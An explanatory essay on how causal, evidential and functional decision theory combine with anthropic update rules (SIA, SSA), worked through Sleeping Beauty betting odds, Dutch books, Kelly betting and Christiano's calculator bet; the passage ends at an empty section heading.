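# Updating on Self-Locating Evidence under Causal, Evidential and Functional Decision Theory

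## Decision theories, self-locating evidence and rules for updating on it

Self-locating evidence is information about where one is in the world, or that one exists in a situation that several observers might share. How an agent should use such evidence depends on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) evaluate a decision by what everyone who decides alike will do. If the agent also raises its credence in worlds with many such deciders, it counts them twice and accepts bets (at 4:1 on a fair coin, in the best-known case) that nobody would agree to in advance. So EDT and FDT seem to require an agent not to update on its observations at all, a result that *Operationalizing FDT*, an essay on making FDT precise, calls "very unfortunate". Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only a decision's physical effects, so an agent that follows it counts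 the copies once and can update. But such an agent also passes up easy gains that depend on copies of itself or on predictions of its choice, and many people reject CDT for that reason.

### What each theory holds fixed

All three theories recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if one performs the act. They disagree about what "probability if one performs the act" means.

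For CDT, Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, describes a procedure. Imagine the universe exactly as it will be at the moment of acting, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forward. Whatever the act cannot cause stays as it was, however strongly it correlates with the act. The philosopher David Lewis wrote this as a formula in which each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now:

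EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K and A)

The probability of K does not vary with A, and that is where the holding fixed happens. EDT replaces it with a conditional probability over states of the world S:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(S and A)

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent evaluates an act A by supposing it has learned that it performs A, then revising its beliefs about everything A is evidence for, including past events and distant places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causal influence with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second. EDT gives such evidential links the same weight as causal ones, while causal decision theory (CDT) ignores them.

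An FDT agent sees itself as choosing the output of its decision algorithm, the procedure that leads from its information to its act. It treats anything that runs the same procedure, and any prediction based on that procedure, as changing with the output. It holds the rest of the world fixed, including things that merely correlate with the choice. FDT therefore tends to recommend the same act as EDT in cases involving copies and predictors, and the same act as CDT in cases involving symptoms, such as a habit that shares a cause with an illness but does not cause it. Determining which facts depend on the output is hard, and Parfit's hitchhiker cannot be analyzed without doing so.

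CDT, EDT and FDT agree on most choices. In the encyclopedia's example, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing is worth 100, studying costs 10, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, against 40 for not studying. CDT gives these numbers because studying causes passing. EDT gives them because, if nothing else links the two, the conditional probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.4. FDT gives them because nobody is copying or predicting the student, so a change in the algorithm's output changes only the student's own act. The encyclopedia also gives a bad argument for not studying, which is that study is wasted whether I am going to pass or fail. This argument is mistaken because it treats the result as fixed when studying affects it.

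CDT and EDT differ on how an agent should treat the decisions of its copies. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that an agent with identical copies will be pretty sure that they decide as it does. Under CDT it should ignore their decisions, because it does not cause them, while under EDT it should take them into account. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) instead distinguishes the theories by what the agent believes, so that the CDT agent thinks its counterpart might do anything and the EDT agent thinks its counterpart will do the same as it does. But CDT does not require this uncertainty, since a CDT agent can be nearly certain that its copy will match it and still not treat the copy's choice as a consequence of its own.

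### Evidence about one's own place

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses the story to show what is peculiar about self-locating beliefs. Perry already knew that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he saw to his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. In a purer example from Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is.

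Ordinary Bayesian conditioning multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability of the evidence in that world, then rescales so that the results sum to 1. Because conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, someone certain on Sunday that it is Sunday would wrongly remain certain of it on Monday. *Belief update* reports wide agreement that conditioning is inadequate for self-locating beliefs but no agreement on what should replace it.

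For decisions that involve copies, a different gap matters more. Let the evidence be "I observe x". A world, described objectively, settles how many observers there are and what each of them observes. It does not settle which of them is me, so it does not supply a probability that *I* observe x. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which argues for keeping EDT and the updates together, breaks the missing number into parts. One needs the probability that I exist at all in world w, and then, given that I exist there, the probability that I am each particular observer. Write n(x,w) for the number of observers in w who have evidence x, and N(w) for the number of all observers in w. If I am equally likely to be any of them,

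P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) · n(x,w) / N(w)

Each of the following assumptions gives a different updating rule. If I was bound to exist in any world suited to my existence, the first factor is 1, which leaves the share of observers who have my evidence. If my chance of existing is instead proportional to the number of observers, N(w) cancels, which leaves n(x,w), the number of observers who have my evidence. A person might also reject the equal spread over observers because "I" names a particular observer who was never going to be anyone else. On that view, all I learn about the world is that somebody in it observes x.

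The probability calculus does not determine which of the readings above is correct. A commenter under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that the essay gives no argument for the equal spread. The objection seems fair, because the essay claims only that the spread is a plausible alternative. *No, you don't need self-locating evidence* rejects the whole category of self-locating evidence, arguing that ordinary reasoning about the outcomes of a probability experiment is enough. But that reasoning still requires specifying which experiment has "I exist and see this" as one of its outcomes, and the readings differ on this point.

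### Three rules and a worked example

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each world by its prior times the number of observers who have one's evidence:

P(w | x) ∝ P(w) · n(x,w)

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) uses their share of a reference class, the set of observers among whom one might have found oneself. With all observers as the class,

P(w | x) ∝ P(w) · n(x,w) / N(w)

Minimal-reference-class SSA shrinks the class to the observers who have exactly one's own evidence. The share is then n(x,w) / n(x,w), which is 1 wherever anyone has the evidence, so the rule only strikes out worlds where nobody does:

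P(w | x) ∝ P(w) if n(x,w) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total.

Suppose a machine picks one of three programs with equal probability and runs it to create people in sealed rooms. These people are the only observers that exist. Program A creates two people, one in a blue room and one in a white room. Program B creates ten, three in blue rooms and seven in white. Program C creates five, all in white rooms. A person who knows this setup wakes up and sees blue walls.

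| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| People who see blue, n | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All people, N | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| SIA | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| SSA, all observers | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Minimal-reference-class SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All the rules eliminate C. SIA favours B over A, because B contains three people who see blue and A contains one. SSA favours A, because half of A's people see blue and only three in ten of B's do. The minimal rule leaves A and B equally likely, as they were before.

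In a variant of the story, the machine creates nobody and instead fills its rooms by drawing at random from a fixed list of ten living people. Someone on the list has a 1/10 chance of ending up in a blue room under A and a 3/10 chance under B, so ordinary conditioning gives 1/4 and 3/4, the same as SIA. SIA in effect treats coming into existence as winning such a draw. In Armstrong's wording, one should reason as if selected at random from all epistemically possible observers, whereas under SSA, one reasons as if selected only from those who actually exist. A large part of the disagreement between defenders of SIA and their opponents is over whether there is any such draw when no list exists.

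SSA's answer depends on the reference class, and it is unclear what would make one class the right one. SIA gives the same answer for every class that includes all the observers who share one's evidence, but the explainer *Anthropics* points out that SIA's standard form does not work for a world with infinitely many such observers.

### Judging a choice before and after the evidence

A policy is *ex ante* optimal if it is best according to the prior, before any evidence comes in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe it as the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. Which policy CDT recommends can depend on how early that time is, so they judge policies by EDT's standard.

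On the *ex interim* view, which the agent takes after updating, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility under its new beliefs. This act is usually also part of the best plan the agent could have made before updating. For example, if the best plan on Monday is to carry an umbrella if it rains on Tuesday, then carrying one is still the best act on a wet Tuesday.

An updateless agent always chooses the policy that is best by the prior and does what that policy prescribes for its situation, so its update rule makes no practical difference. Minimal-reference-class SSA, which is easily confused with updatelessness, is a rule about what to believe. An agent can form its beliefs by that rule and still choose each act from the *ex interim* view.

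A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way, so they are sure to lose 20 cents. When the bets are offered at different times or to different copies of the agent, a sure loss counts against the agent only if its selves at those times, or its copies, ought to act as a team. Some philosophers deny that they should.

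The idea of ratifiability comes from Richard Jeffrey, and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* describes a ratifiable act as one "that is optimal if chosen". For a CDT agent with copies, a policy is ratifiable if CDT gives no reason to depart from it once the agent expects to follow it. A ratifiable policy can still be poor. Suppose two copies win $10 if both go right, $1 if both go left and nothing if they split up. "Go left" is ratifiable because a copy that expects the other to go left would lose the $1 by going right.

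### Beliefs and choices as separate settings

An update rule determines what an agent believes, and a decision theory determines what it maximises given those beliefs. Any of the rules can be combined with any of the theories. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) treat the two separately. One of their solution concepts combines EDT with "generalized double halving", which is in effect the minimal rule. Another uses "generalized thirding", which is SIA for problems with several steps. Cooper and colleagues pair generalized thirding with CDT.

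An agent's decision theory and updating rule can offset each other. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA, so one cannot infer either the theory or the rule from the agent's acts alone. For the same reason, a Dutch book tests the two in combination. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) observes that Dutch book arguments against a credence seem to succeed or fail depending on whether the agent is causal or evidential. According to *Anthropics*, the minimal rule yields *ex ante* optimal decisions when paired with an EDT-like theory, and SIA can do so when paired with a CDT-like one, but SSA with a wider reference class does not do so with any standard decision theory.

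One could take this as advice to choose one's beliefs to suit one's decision theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls that "bizarrely ad hoc", since how likely a world is should not depend on how one thinks one ought to act. The objection has some force, and it is stronger once preferences are considered, because the double count arises only if the agent values its copies' winnings as it values its own. A selfish EDT agent, indifferent to what its copies win, does not double count, so it can use SIA and bet at odds that match its credences. Armstrong accordingly separates selfish agents from those who care about everyone's total or average welfare, and argues that the betting problems have no definite answer until someone specifies which kind of agent is betting.

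## Sleeping Beauty: the betting odds each combination accepts

Sleeping Beauty is the usual problem for testing an update rule together with a decision theory. It mostly avoids the question of whether an agent cares what its copies win, because the "copies" are the same woman on different days and all the money goes to her.

### The problem and its two answers

Elga (2000) describes the experiment in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

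Elga answers 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads. He also has an argument that does not rely on repetition. Monday-with-tails and Tuesday-with-tails feel the same to Beauty, so she should find them equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they can wait until Monday night to toss it. If they do, and they tell her on waking that it is Monday, she is considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so she should also find Monday-with-heads and Monday-with-tails equally likely. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in one of them. SIA gives the same answer because it multiplies each outcome's prior of 1/2 by its number of awakenings, which is one for heads and two for tails.

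David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking. She knew on Sunday that she would wake however the coin landed, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. His supporters are called halfers, and Elga's are called thirders.

Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if she then learns that it is Monday. Lewis assigns 1/2 to Monday-with-heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings. Ruling out Tuesday raises her credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which is strange for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends 2/3 for the case where the toss happens on Sunday, on the grounds that moving the toss to Monday night gives Beauty extra information. But the timing doesn't affect anything that happens to her, so it is hard to see why it should affect her credence.

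The 2/3 credence also exposes her to a Dutch book, as Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008. Suppose she is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads, and another on Monday, once she knows the day, that wins $11 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Lewis's halfer accepts both bets and loses $4 either way. Her decision theory makes no difference, because she faces each bet only once. "Double halfers" avoid this loss by keeping their credence in heads at 1/2 after learning the day, as minimal-reference-class SSA requires. Both kinds of halfer have the same credences about the coin on first waking, so the calculations below apply to both.

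### How much each agent will stake on tails

Suppose that at every awakening the researchers offer Beauty the same bet on tails. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $x if it landed heads. Suppose also that she is sure she will make the same choice both times if she wakes twice, since she will be in the same state of mind. What is the largest x she will accept?

Evaluated on Sunday, a policy of accepting wins $2 on tails, because she bets twice, and loses $x on heads, so its expected value is ½ · 2 − ½ · x. The *ex ante* optimal policy is therefore to accept at any stake below $2, or odds up to 2:1.

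On waking, a CDT agent counts only the bet she is being offered. If the coin landed tails, she may also win $1 at another awakening, but her present choice does not cause that win, so it adds the same amount to the value of accepting and of declining. An EDT agent counts both wins, because accepting now is conclusive evidence that she accepts on the other day. Either agent may be a thirder or a halfer, which gives four combinations.

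| Agent on waking | Credence in tails | Winnings she counts on tails | Value of accepting | Odds she accepts, up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT thirder | 2/3 | $1 | 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · x | 2:1 |
| EDT thirder | 2/3 | $2 | 2/3 · 2 − 1/3 · x | 4:1 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 | $2 | 1/2 · 2 − 1/2 · x | 2:1 |
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | $1 | 1/2 · 1 − 1/2 · x | 1:1 |

Two of the four combinations, the CDT thirder and the EDT halfer, match the Sunday policy. The EDT thirder bets too much. She accepts a stake of $3 because she thinks the bet is worth about 33 cents, but in a hundred runs of the experiment with fifty heads and fifty tails she would win $100 and lose $150. The CDT halfer bets too little, declining a stake of $1.50 even though accepting it would win her $100 and lose her $75 over the same hundred runs.

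The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer accept the same bets even though they disagree about the probability of heads. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post from 2008, gives the example of a bet that wins Beauty $60 on heads and loses her $40 at each awakening on tails. An EDT halfer gives heads probability 1/2 but expects ½ · 60 − ½ · 80 = −$10 from betting, so she turns down a bet that would look good to anyone who made it only once. The post objects that Beauty shouldn't follow EDT, because the −$10 measures how welcome the news of her betting would be, while a rational choice should depend on what the bet causes.

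### The general rule: p, n and u

The same arithmetic works for any number of worlds and copies. Let a world have prior probability p and contain n copies of the agent, all facing the same choice, and let the act under consideration pay u to each copy in that world. Suppose the agent cares about the sum over copies. Judged by the prior, a policy of performing the act is worth

Σ p · n · u

where the sum runs over the worlds. After an SIA update, the probability of each world is p · n / Z, where Z is the sum of p · n over all worlds. Z is the same whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on which act comes out best. A CDT agent multiplies this probability by u, the payoff she causes. An EDT agent multiplies it by n · u, the payoff to everyone who chooses as she does. Leaving out Z, the four combinations maximise these sums:

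- CDT with SIA: Σ p · n · u
- EDT with SIA: Σ p · n² · u
- EDT without the update: Σ p · n · u
- CDT without the update: Σ p · u

This is where the double counting comes from. There is one n in the *ex ante* value. SIA puts an n into the probabilities and EDT puts an n into the payoffs, so an agent needs exactly one of them to get back to the policy it would have chosen in advance. (Minimal-reference-class SSA counts as "without the update" here, because the worlds it strikes out contribute nothing to the *ex ante* sum anyway.)

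The gap grows quickly with the number of awakenings. If tails led to 1,000 awakenings instead of two, the *ex ante* policy would accept odds of up to 1,000:1 on tails, and an EDT thirder would accept odds of up to 1,000,000:1.

The derivation assumes that payoffs add up across copies and that the copies are certain to choose alike. If payoffs instead depend on how the copies' acts combine, as in the absent-minded driver problem, CDT with SIA guarantees only that the best policy is ratifiable. To relax the second assumption, suppose Beauty's accepting raises the probability that she accepts on the other day by d, which can range from 0 to 1. An EDT agent then counts 1 + d dollars on tails instead of 2, so the EDT thirder accepts odds up to 2(1 + d):1 and the EDT halfer up to (1 + d):1. With d = 1 these are the 4:1 and 2:1 in the table, and with d = 0 EDT gives the same odds as CDT.

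So the EDT halfer matches the *ex ante* policy only when the correlation is perfect. If d is 1/2, she accepts odds only up to 1.5:1 and declines bets she would have wanted on Sunday. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes this point against people who give up updating to avoid double counting, since an agent who does so gives loosely correlated copies less than full weight. I think this is a real weakness of pairing EDT with halving, but d should be close to 1 for Beauty, because her two awakenings are as alike as the drug can make them.

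### Two Dutch books

Some combinations do badly on average on the bets above. Showing that an agent loses money however the coin lands requires a Dutch book, and the bookmaker has to follow some rules. Joseph Halpern once proposed a book against thirders with one bet on Sunday and another on Monday only. Christopher Hitchcock objected in 2004 that it depends on deceiving Beauty. If she knows that the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she learns from his arrival that it is Monday, her credence in heads returns to 1/2, and she declines the bet. Hitchcock proposed instead that the bookmaker sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule and take the same drug. He then knows no more than she does and has to offer the same bet at every awakening.

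Rachael Briggs's 2010 Dutch book against EDT thirders follows this rule. Let ε be a small amount of money, say one cent, that makes each bet slightly attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday bet | +15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Waking bet, at each awakening | −20 + ε | +5 + ε |

On Sunday everyone gives heads 1/2, so the Sunday bet is worth ½(15 + 2ε) + ½(−15 + ε) = 3ε/2 and Beauty takes it. On waking, an EDT thirder gives tails 2/3 and counts the tails winnings twice. The waking bet is then worth

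1/3 · (−20 + ε) + 2/3 · 2 · (5 + ε) = 5ε/3

which is positive, so she takes that too. If the coin lands heads, she ends up with 15 + 2ε − 20 + ε = −5 + 3ε. If it lands tails, she ends up with −15 + ε + 2(5 + ε) = −5 + 3ε. She loses almost $5 either way.

A CDT thirder takes the Sunday bet but declines the waking bet, because she values it at 1/3 · (−20 + ε) + 2/3 · (5 + ε) = −10/3 + ε. An EDT halfer values it at −5 + 3ε/2 and also declines. Of the four combinations, only the EDT thirder accepts odds of nearly 4:1 on tails, so only she is vulnerable to the Dutch book.

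Hitchcock had already published a book that works in the opposite direction, against CDT halfers:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday bet | −15 + 2ε | +15 + ε |
| Waking bet, at each awakening | +10 + ε | −10 + ε |

A CDT halfer treats the waking bet as a single bet worth ½(10 + ε) + ½(−10 + ε) = ε, so she accepts it each time she wakes, which is twice if the coin landed tails. Including the Sunday bet, her total is −15 + 2ε + 10 + ε = −5 + 3ε on heads and 15 + ε − 20 + 2ε = −5 + 3ε on tails. A CDT thirder declines the waking bet because she thinks tails is more likely, and an EDT halfer declines it because she counts a loss of nearly $20 on tails.

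Hitchcock's Dutch book was meant to count against halving in general. Frank Arntzenius had seen the difficulty in 2002, when he noticed that only a causal decision theorist would accept a similar set of bets. He compared Beauty's two awakenings to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom may treat the other's choice either as settled or as evidentially linked to their own. A credence of 1/2 does not by itself commit anyone to betting at even odds when the bet may be offered again. Briggs worked this out in detail and concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

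These two combinations never accept a set of bets that loses money in every outcome, provided the waking bets are the same at every awakening and Beauty makes the same choice each time. Both accept a waking bet only if Σ p · n · u is positive, so every bet they accept, on Sunday or later, adds to their expected winnings as judged on Sunday. A set of bets that loses money in every outcome would lower those expected winnings. The EDT halfer's safety from such losses depends heavily on the awakenings being indistinguishable, and *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* presents a variant of the problem in which she loses too.

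### Does the EDT thirder make a mistake?

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an EDT thirder who loses $5 to Briggs's bookmaker has not done anything irrational, even though the loss suggests otherwise. Under EDT, an agent chooses the best act available at the time, and committing to a policy can be one of the available acts.

If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to commit to taking only the Sunday bet, because she has no self-locating evidence yet and can see that taking both bets guarantees a loss. She then avoids the guaranteed loss. If she can't bind herself, she takes the Sunday bet and is offered the waking bet when she wakes, too late to undo the first. She now believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, and that accepting means winning twice if the coin landed tails, so the waking bet looks good to her whether or not she took the Sunday bet.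 She never chooses an act that looks worse to her than another she could have chosen.

I think this correctly describes what EDT says, but it does not quite remove the worry, because Beauty can predict that her opinion of the waking bet will change. On Sunday she values a policy of accepting it at ½(−20 + ε) + ½ · 2 · (5 + ε) = −5 + 3ε/2, so she would pay almost $5 for a device that stops her from accepting. Foreseeing that she will accept the waking bet gives her no reason to refuse the Sunday bet, since she gains 3ε/2 in expectation from the Sunday bet whatever she expects to do later. Once awake, she would be glad to find the device broken, even though her values haven't changed and she has learned nothing that she did not expect to learn.

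People who demand dynamic consistency think that this is a defect. They hold that a rational agent shouldn't make a plan that it can expect to abandon merely because time has passed. They can also ask in what sense Beauty endorses the thirder's credence if she would bind herself in advance to avoid acting on it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that she uses her beliefs whenever she actually has a decision to make. If she committed herself on Sunday, she can no longer accept the waking bet, so it doesn't matter that the bet would have looked attractive. An agent can consistently act on its updated beliefs when it is free to choose and still keep a commitment that binds it.

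That reply shows that the position is consistent, but a defender of dynamic consistency also wants the free agent and the bound agent to do the same thing, since they differ only in whether someone sold them a commitment device on Sunday. The crux seems to be whether one ought to want this. Brian Hedden, whose defence of "time-slice rationality" the essay's author recommends in a comment, holds that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single time. If he is right, Beauty on Monday is not rationally required to follow the plans she made on Sunday, and a sure loss that results from her choices on both days does not show that she was irrational on either.

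A stronger objection is that decisions should be *ex ante* optimal as a basic principle. The essay answers that once an agent no longer occupies the earlier perspective, it has no reason to give weight to the world in which the coin landed the other way, because that world does not exist. This answer is somewhat persuasive when the agent has seen the coin. But Beauty hasn't seen it when she wakes, so as far as she knows, heads and tails are both still possible. She and her Sunday self consider the same two outcomes with the same payoffs and differ only in how much weight they give each one. The appeal to a nonexistent world therefore doesn't explain why Beauty should use her waking weights instead of her Sunday ones.

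One commenter on the essay argues that an agent has a reason to modify itself if it expects its future selves to update and then act against its present preferences. If most agents modify themselves so that their future selves don't update, nearly all agents that ever exist will have stopped updating, which is odd if updating is correct. The author replies that those later agents don't update because a predecessor bound them, and that an agent without such a predecessor is in a different position. That seems right to me, but it still means that agents who combine EDT with SIA will discard the combination whenever they can do so beforehand.

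### Rejecting causal decision theory instead

Beauty can avoid both Dutch books as a CDT thirder or an EDT halfer, and the betting arguments so far don't favour either. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* gives three arguments that CDT is unsuitable for this problem. If it is unsuitable, the right credence would be 1/2, since Briggs's Dutch book rules out EDT thirders.

CDT holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause, whether past or future. Because of the drug, Monday's choice has no effect on Tuesday's, so CDT holds Tuesday's choice fixed even if today is Monday. Some might object that CDT is meant for cases like Newcomb's problem, where the facts that matter are already settled when the agent acts, whereas Beauty's choice on Tuesday is still to come if today is Monday. Both halfers and thirders think Monday is more likely than Tuesday, but this doesn't affect what CDT holds fixed, since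 Monday's choice cannot cause Tuesday's.

The paper also points out that a CDT halfer who faces Hitchcock's waking bet may expect to lose money whether she accepts or declines. Let q be her probability of accepting on the other day, if there is one. Declining is worth q(−5 + ε/2), and accepting is worth ε more. Both values are negative when ε is small and q is high, so on this argument a rational Beauty would refuse to take part in the experiment or ask the researchers to stop it. If she is certain she'll also accept on the other day, she should want to face the bet only when ε is greater than 10/3.

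At the threshold of ε = 10/3, the waking bet wins $13.33 on heads and loses $6.67 on tails, which are exactly the 2:1 odds that an EDT halfer requires. The argument reaches the right odds by adding up the losses from both awakenings, but a CDT agent deciding whether to accept today's bet has no reason to do that. Leaving the experiment is a further option that the bookmaker didn't offer. A Beauty who declined at every awakening would also lose nothing on the waking bets, so the paper is wrong to claim that she is certain to lose whatever she does.

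The last reason involves a version in which tails leads to 100 awakenings. Beauty is then less likely to make the same choice every time, which should make CDT's reasoning more appropriate, yet a CDT halfer now loses about $1,000 on tails. An EDT halfer can comfortably refuse the bet. This is a good objection to being a CDT halfer, but a CDT thirder gives heads a probability of 1/101, values the waking bet at about −$9.80, and also refuses it comfortably. The paper's case for halving therefore depends on some other reason to reject CDT, which Sleeping Beauty doesn't supply.

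### Betting a share of one's wealth

All these calculations assume that Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings in dollars. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) attributes the trouble to this assumption. His Beauty bets a fraction of her wealth at even odds, and she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions of the experiment. This is the Kelly criterion, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

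The difference is large. If Beauty maximised her expected wealth, she would stake everything on tails on Sunday and at every awakening. Half the time she would end up with eight times her original wealth and half the time with nothing, and if she kept repeating the experiment she would eventually go bankrupt. Under the Kelly criterion she doesn't bet on Sunday at all. At each awakening she bets a fraction b on tails, so that heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b and tails multiplies it by (1 + b)². Judged on Sunday, she should maximise

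½ log(1 − b) + ½ · 2 log(1 + b)

and the best fraction is b = 1/3. On waking, a thirder who considers the single bet in front of her maximises

⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b)

which is the same function multiplied by 2/3, so she also bets a third of her wealth. Her plan on Sunday and her choice on waking agree.

Abramowitz then proves that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts only bets that, taken singly, make her wealth grow. A halfer who assesses bets in the same way is still vulnerable. For example, she will accept a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each waking, she will then accept a bet that adds half to her current wealth on heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on tails. She ends up a little poorer on heads, and with about 8/9 of her original wealth on tails.

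He also objects to Hitchcock's book because no sensible person would keep accepting near-even bets of a fixed size, since a long enough run of them leads to ruin. I don't find this convincing, because the bookmaker can divide all the stakes by a thousand. When the stakes are tiny compared with Beauty's wealth, maximising the logarithm of her wealth is almost the same as maximising dollars.

The agreement between Sunday and waking also depends less on the Kelly criterion than it first appears. Abramowitz's thirder gives tails 2/3 and counts only one bet, as a CDT thirder does, and a CDT thirder's choices on Sunday and on waking already agreed when she was maximising dollars. An EDT thirder who adopts the Kelly criterion and counts the growth from both tails awakenings maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ · 2 log(1 + b), for which the best fraction is 3/5. Over many repetitions her wealth grows by about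 1.2% per experiment, compared with about 8.9% for someone who bets a third.

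## The calculator bet: double counting with ordinary evidence

In Sleeping Beauty, the coin determines how many awakenings there are. Double counting can also occur when the number of observers is fixed. In an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, every possible world contains the same number of observers and the evidence is a calculator reading. An EDT agent that updates on the reading still bets far too much.

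### The bet and its four assumptions

Let X be a mathematical statement that the agent can't check in its head, such as "139,926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314,159", which means that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. The agent gives X a probability of 50%. It has a calculator that displays the right answer 99% of the time and errs at random otherwise. If the calculator displays "true", what odds should the agent accept on X?

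Christiano thinks the answer is clearly 99:1, meaning that the agent should risk up to $99 to win $1. But EDT gives a different answer under four assumptions:

1. The agent is impartial. It cares about the total that all its copies win, and every dollar counts the same.
2. The universe is so large that it contains a huge number N of copies of the agent, all facing this decision with calculators of their own.
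3. The agent treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about anything else, so "X is true" and "X is false" work like two possible worlds.
4. The agent updates on what it sees, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility given its updated beliefs.

Christiano finds the assumption about copies plausible, mainly because under no-collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics, the different results of a random event all occur, each in its own branch.

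X has the same truth value everywhere, but the calculators err independently. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and if X is false, 0.01N copies do. The agent is certain that all the copies who see "true" will choose as it does. Suppose the bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $L if X is false. After updating, the agent is 99% confident in X, so under EDT the bet is worth

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × L

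This is positive for any L below 9,801. The agent accepts odds of up to 9,801:1, which would suit somebody who was 99.99% sure.

A CDT agent with the same beliefs counts only its own bet, worth 0.99 − 0.01 × L, and accepts odds up to 99:1. If an EDT agent doesn't update, it values the bet at ½ × 0.99N − ½ × 0.01N × L and also accepts odds up to 99:1. The EDT agent that does update double counts through the same n-squared weighting as in Sleeping Beauty, except that n is now the number of copies who see "true".

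Christiano's own example has a stake of $1,000. The updating EDT agent values this bet at about 0.88N dollars. But before anyone looks at a calculator, the policy of taking it has an expected value of ½ × 0.99N − ½ × 10N, a loss of about 4.5N dollars.

Since both worlds contain N copies, SIA and SSA with all observers as the reference class agree that X is 99% likely. So an EDT agent can't avoid the problem by choosing between those two rules. Nobody's existence depends on X, and the same problem would arise with a thermometer or a medical test instead of the calculator.

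### What changes with fewer copies

If there is instead only one agent in each world, its bet after updating is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × L under EDT, because there are no other copies to count. The policy of betting on "true" is worth ½ × 0.99 − ½ × 0.01 × L when judged in advance. Both values reach zero at L = 99, so the gap disappears.

The calculator's reliability affects the chance that a given agent sees "true". When there are many copies of the agent, it also determines how many of them see "true", and an updating EDT agent counts the reliability twice, once for each effect.

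The gap opens as soon as there is a second copy. With k copies in each world, an agent who sees "true" expects 0.99(k − 1) of the others to see it if X is true and 0.01(k − 1) of them if X is false. Its break-even stake is then

L = 99 × (1 + 0.99(k − 1)) / (1 + 0.01(k − 1))

The table compares this agent with an EDT agent that uses minimal-reference-class SSA, which only rules out worlds where nobody sees "true".

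| Copies in each world | EDT odds after the SIA update | Credence in X under the minimal rule | EDT odds with the minimal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99:1 | 99% | 99:1 |
| 2 | 195:1 | 98% | 99:1 |
| 101 | 4,950:1 | 61% | 99:1 |
| Very many | 9,801:1 | 50% | 99:1 |

The minimal rule always gives sensible odds, but the credences that go with them are peculiar. The more copies there are, the more likely it is that at least one copy's calculator wrongly displays "true", so the less the rule can exclude. An agent who follows the rule therefore needs to know how large the universe is to determine its credence in X.

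### How an agent that never updates seems to learn

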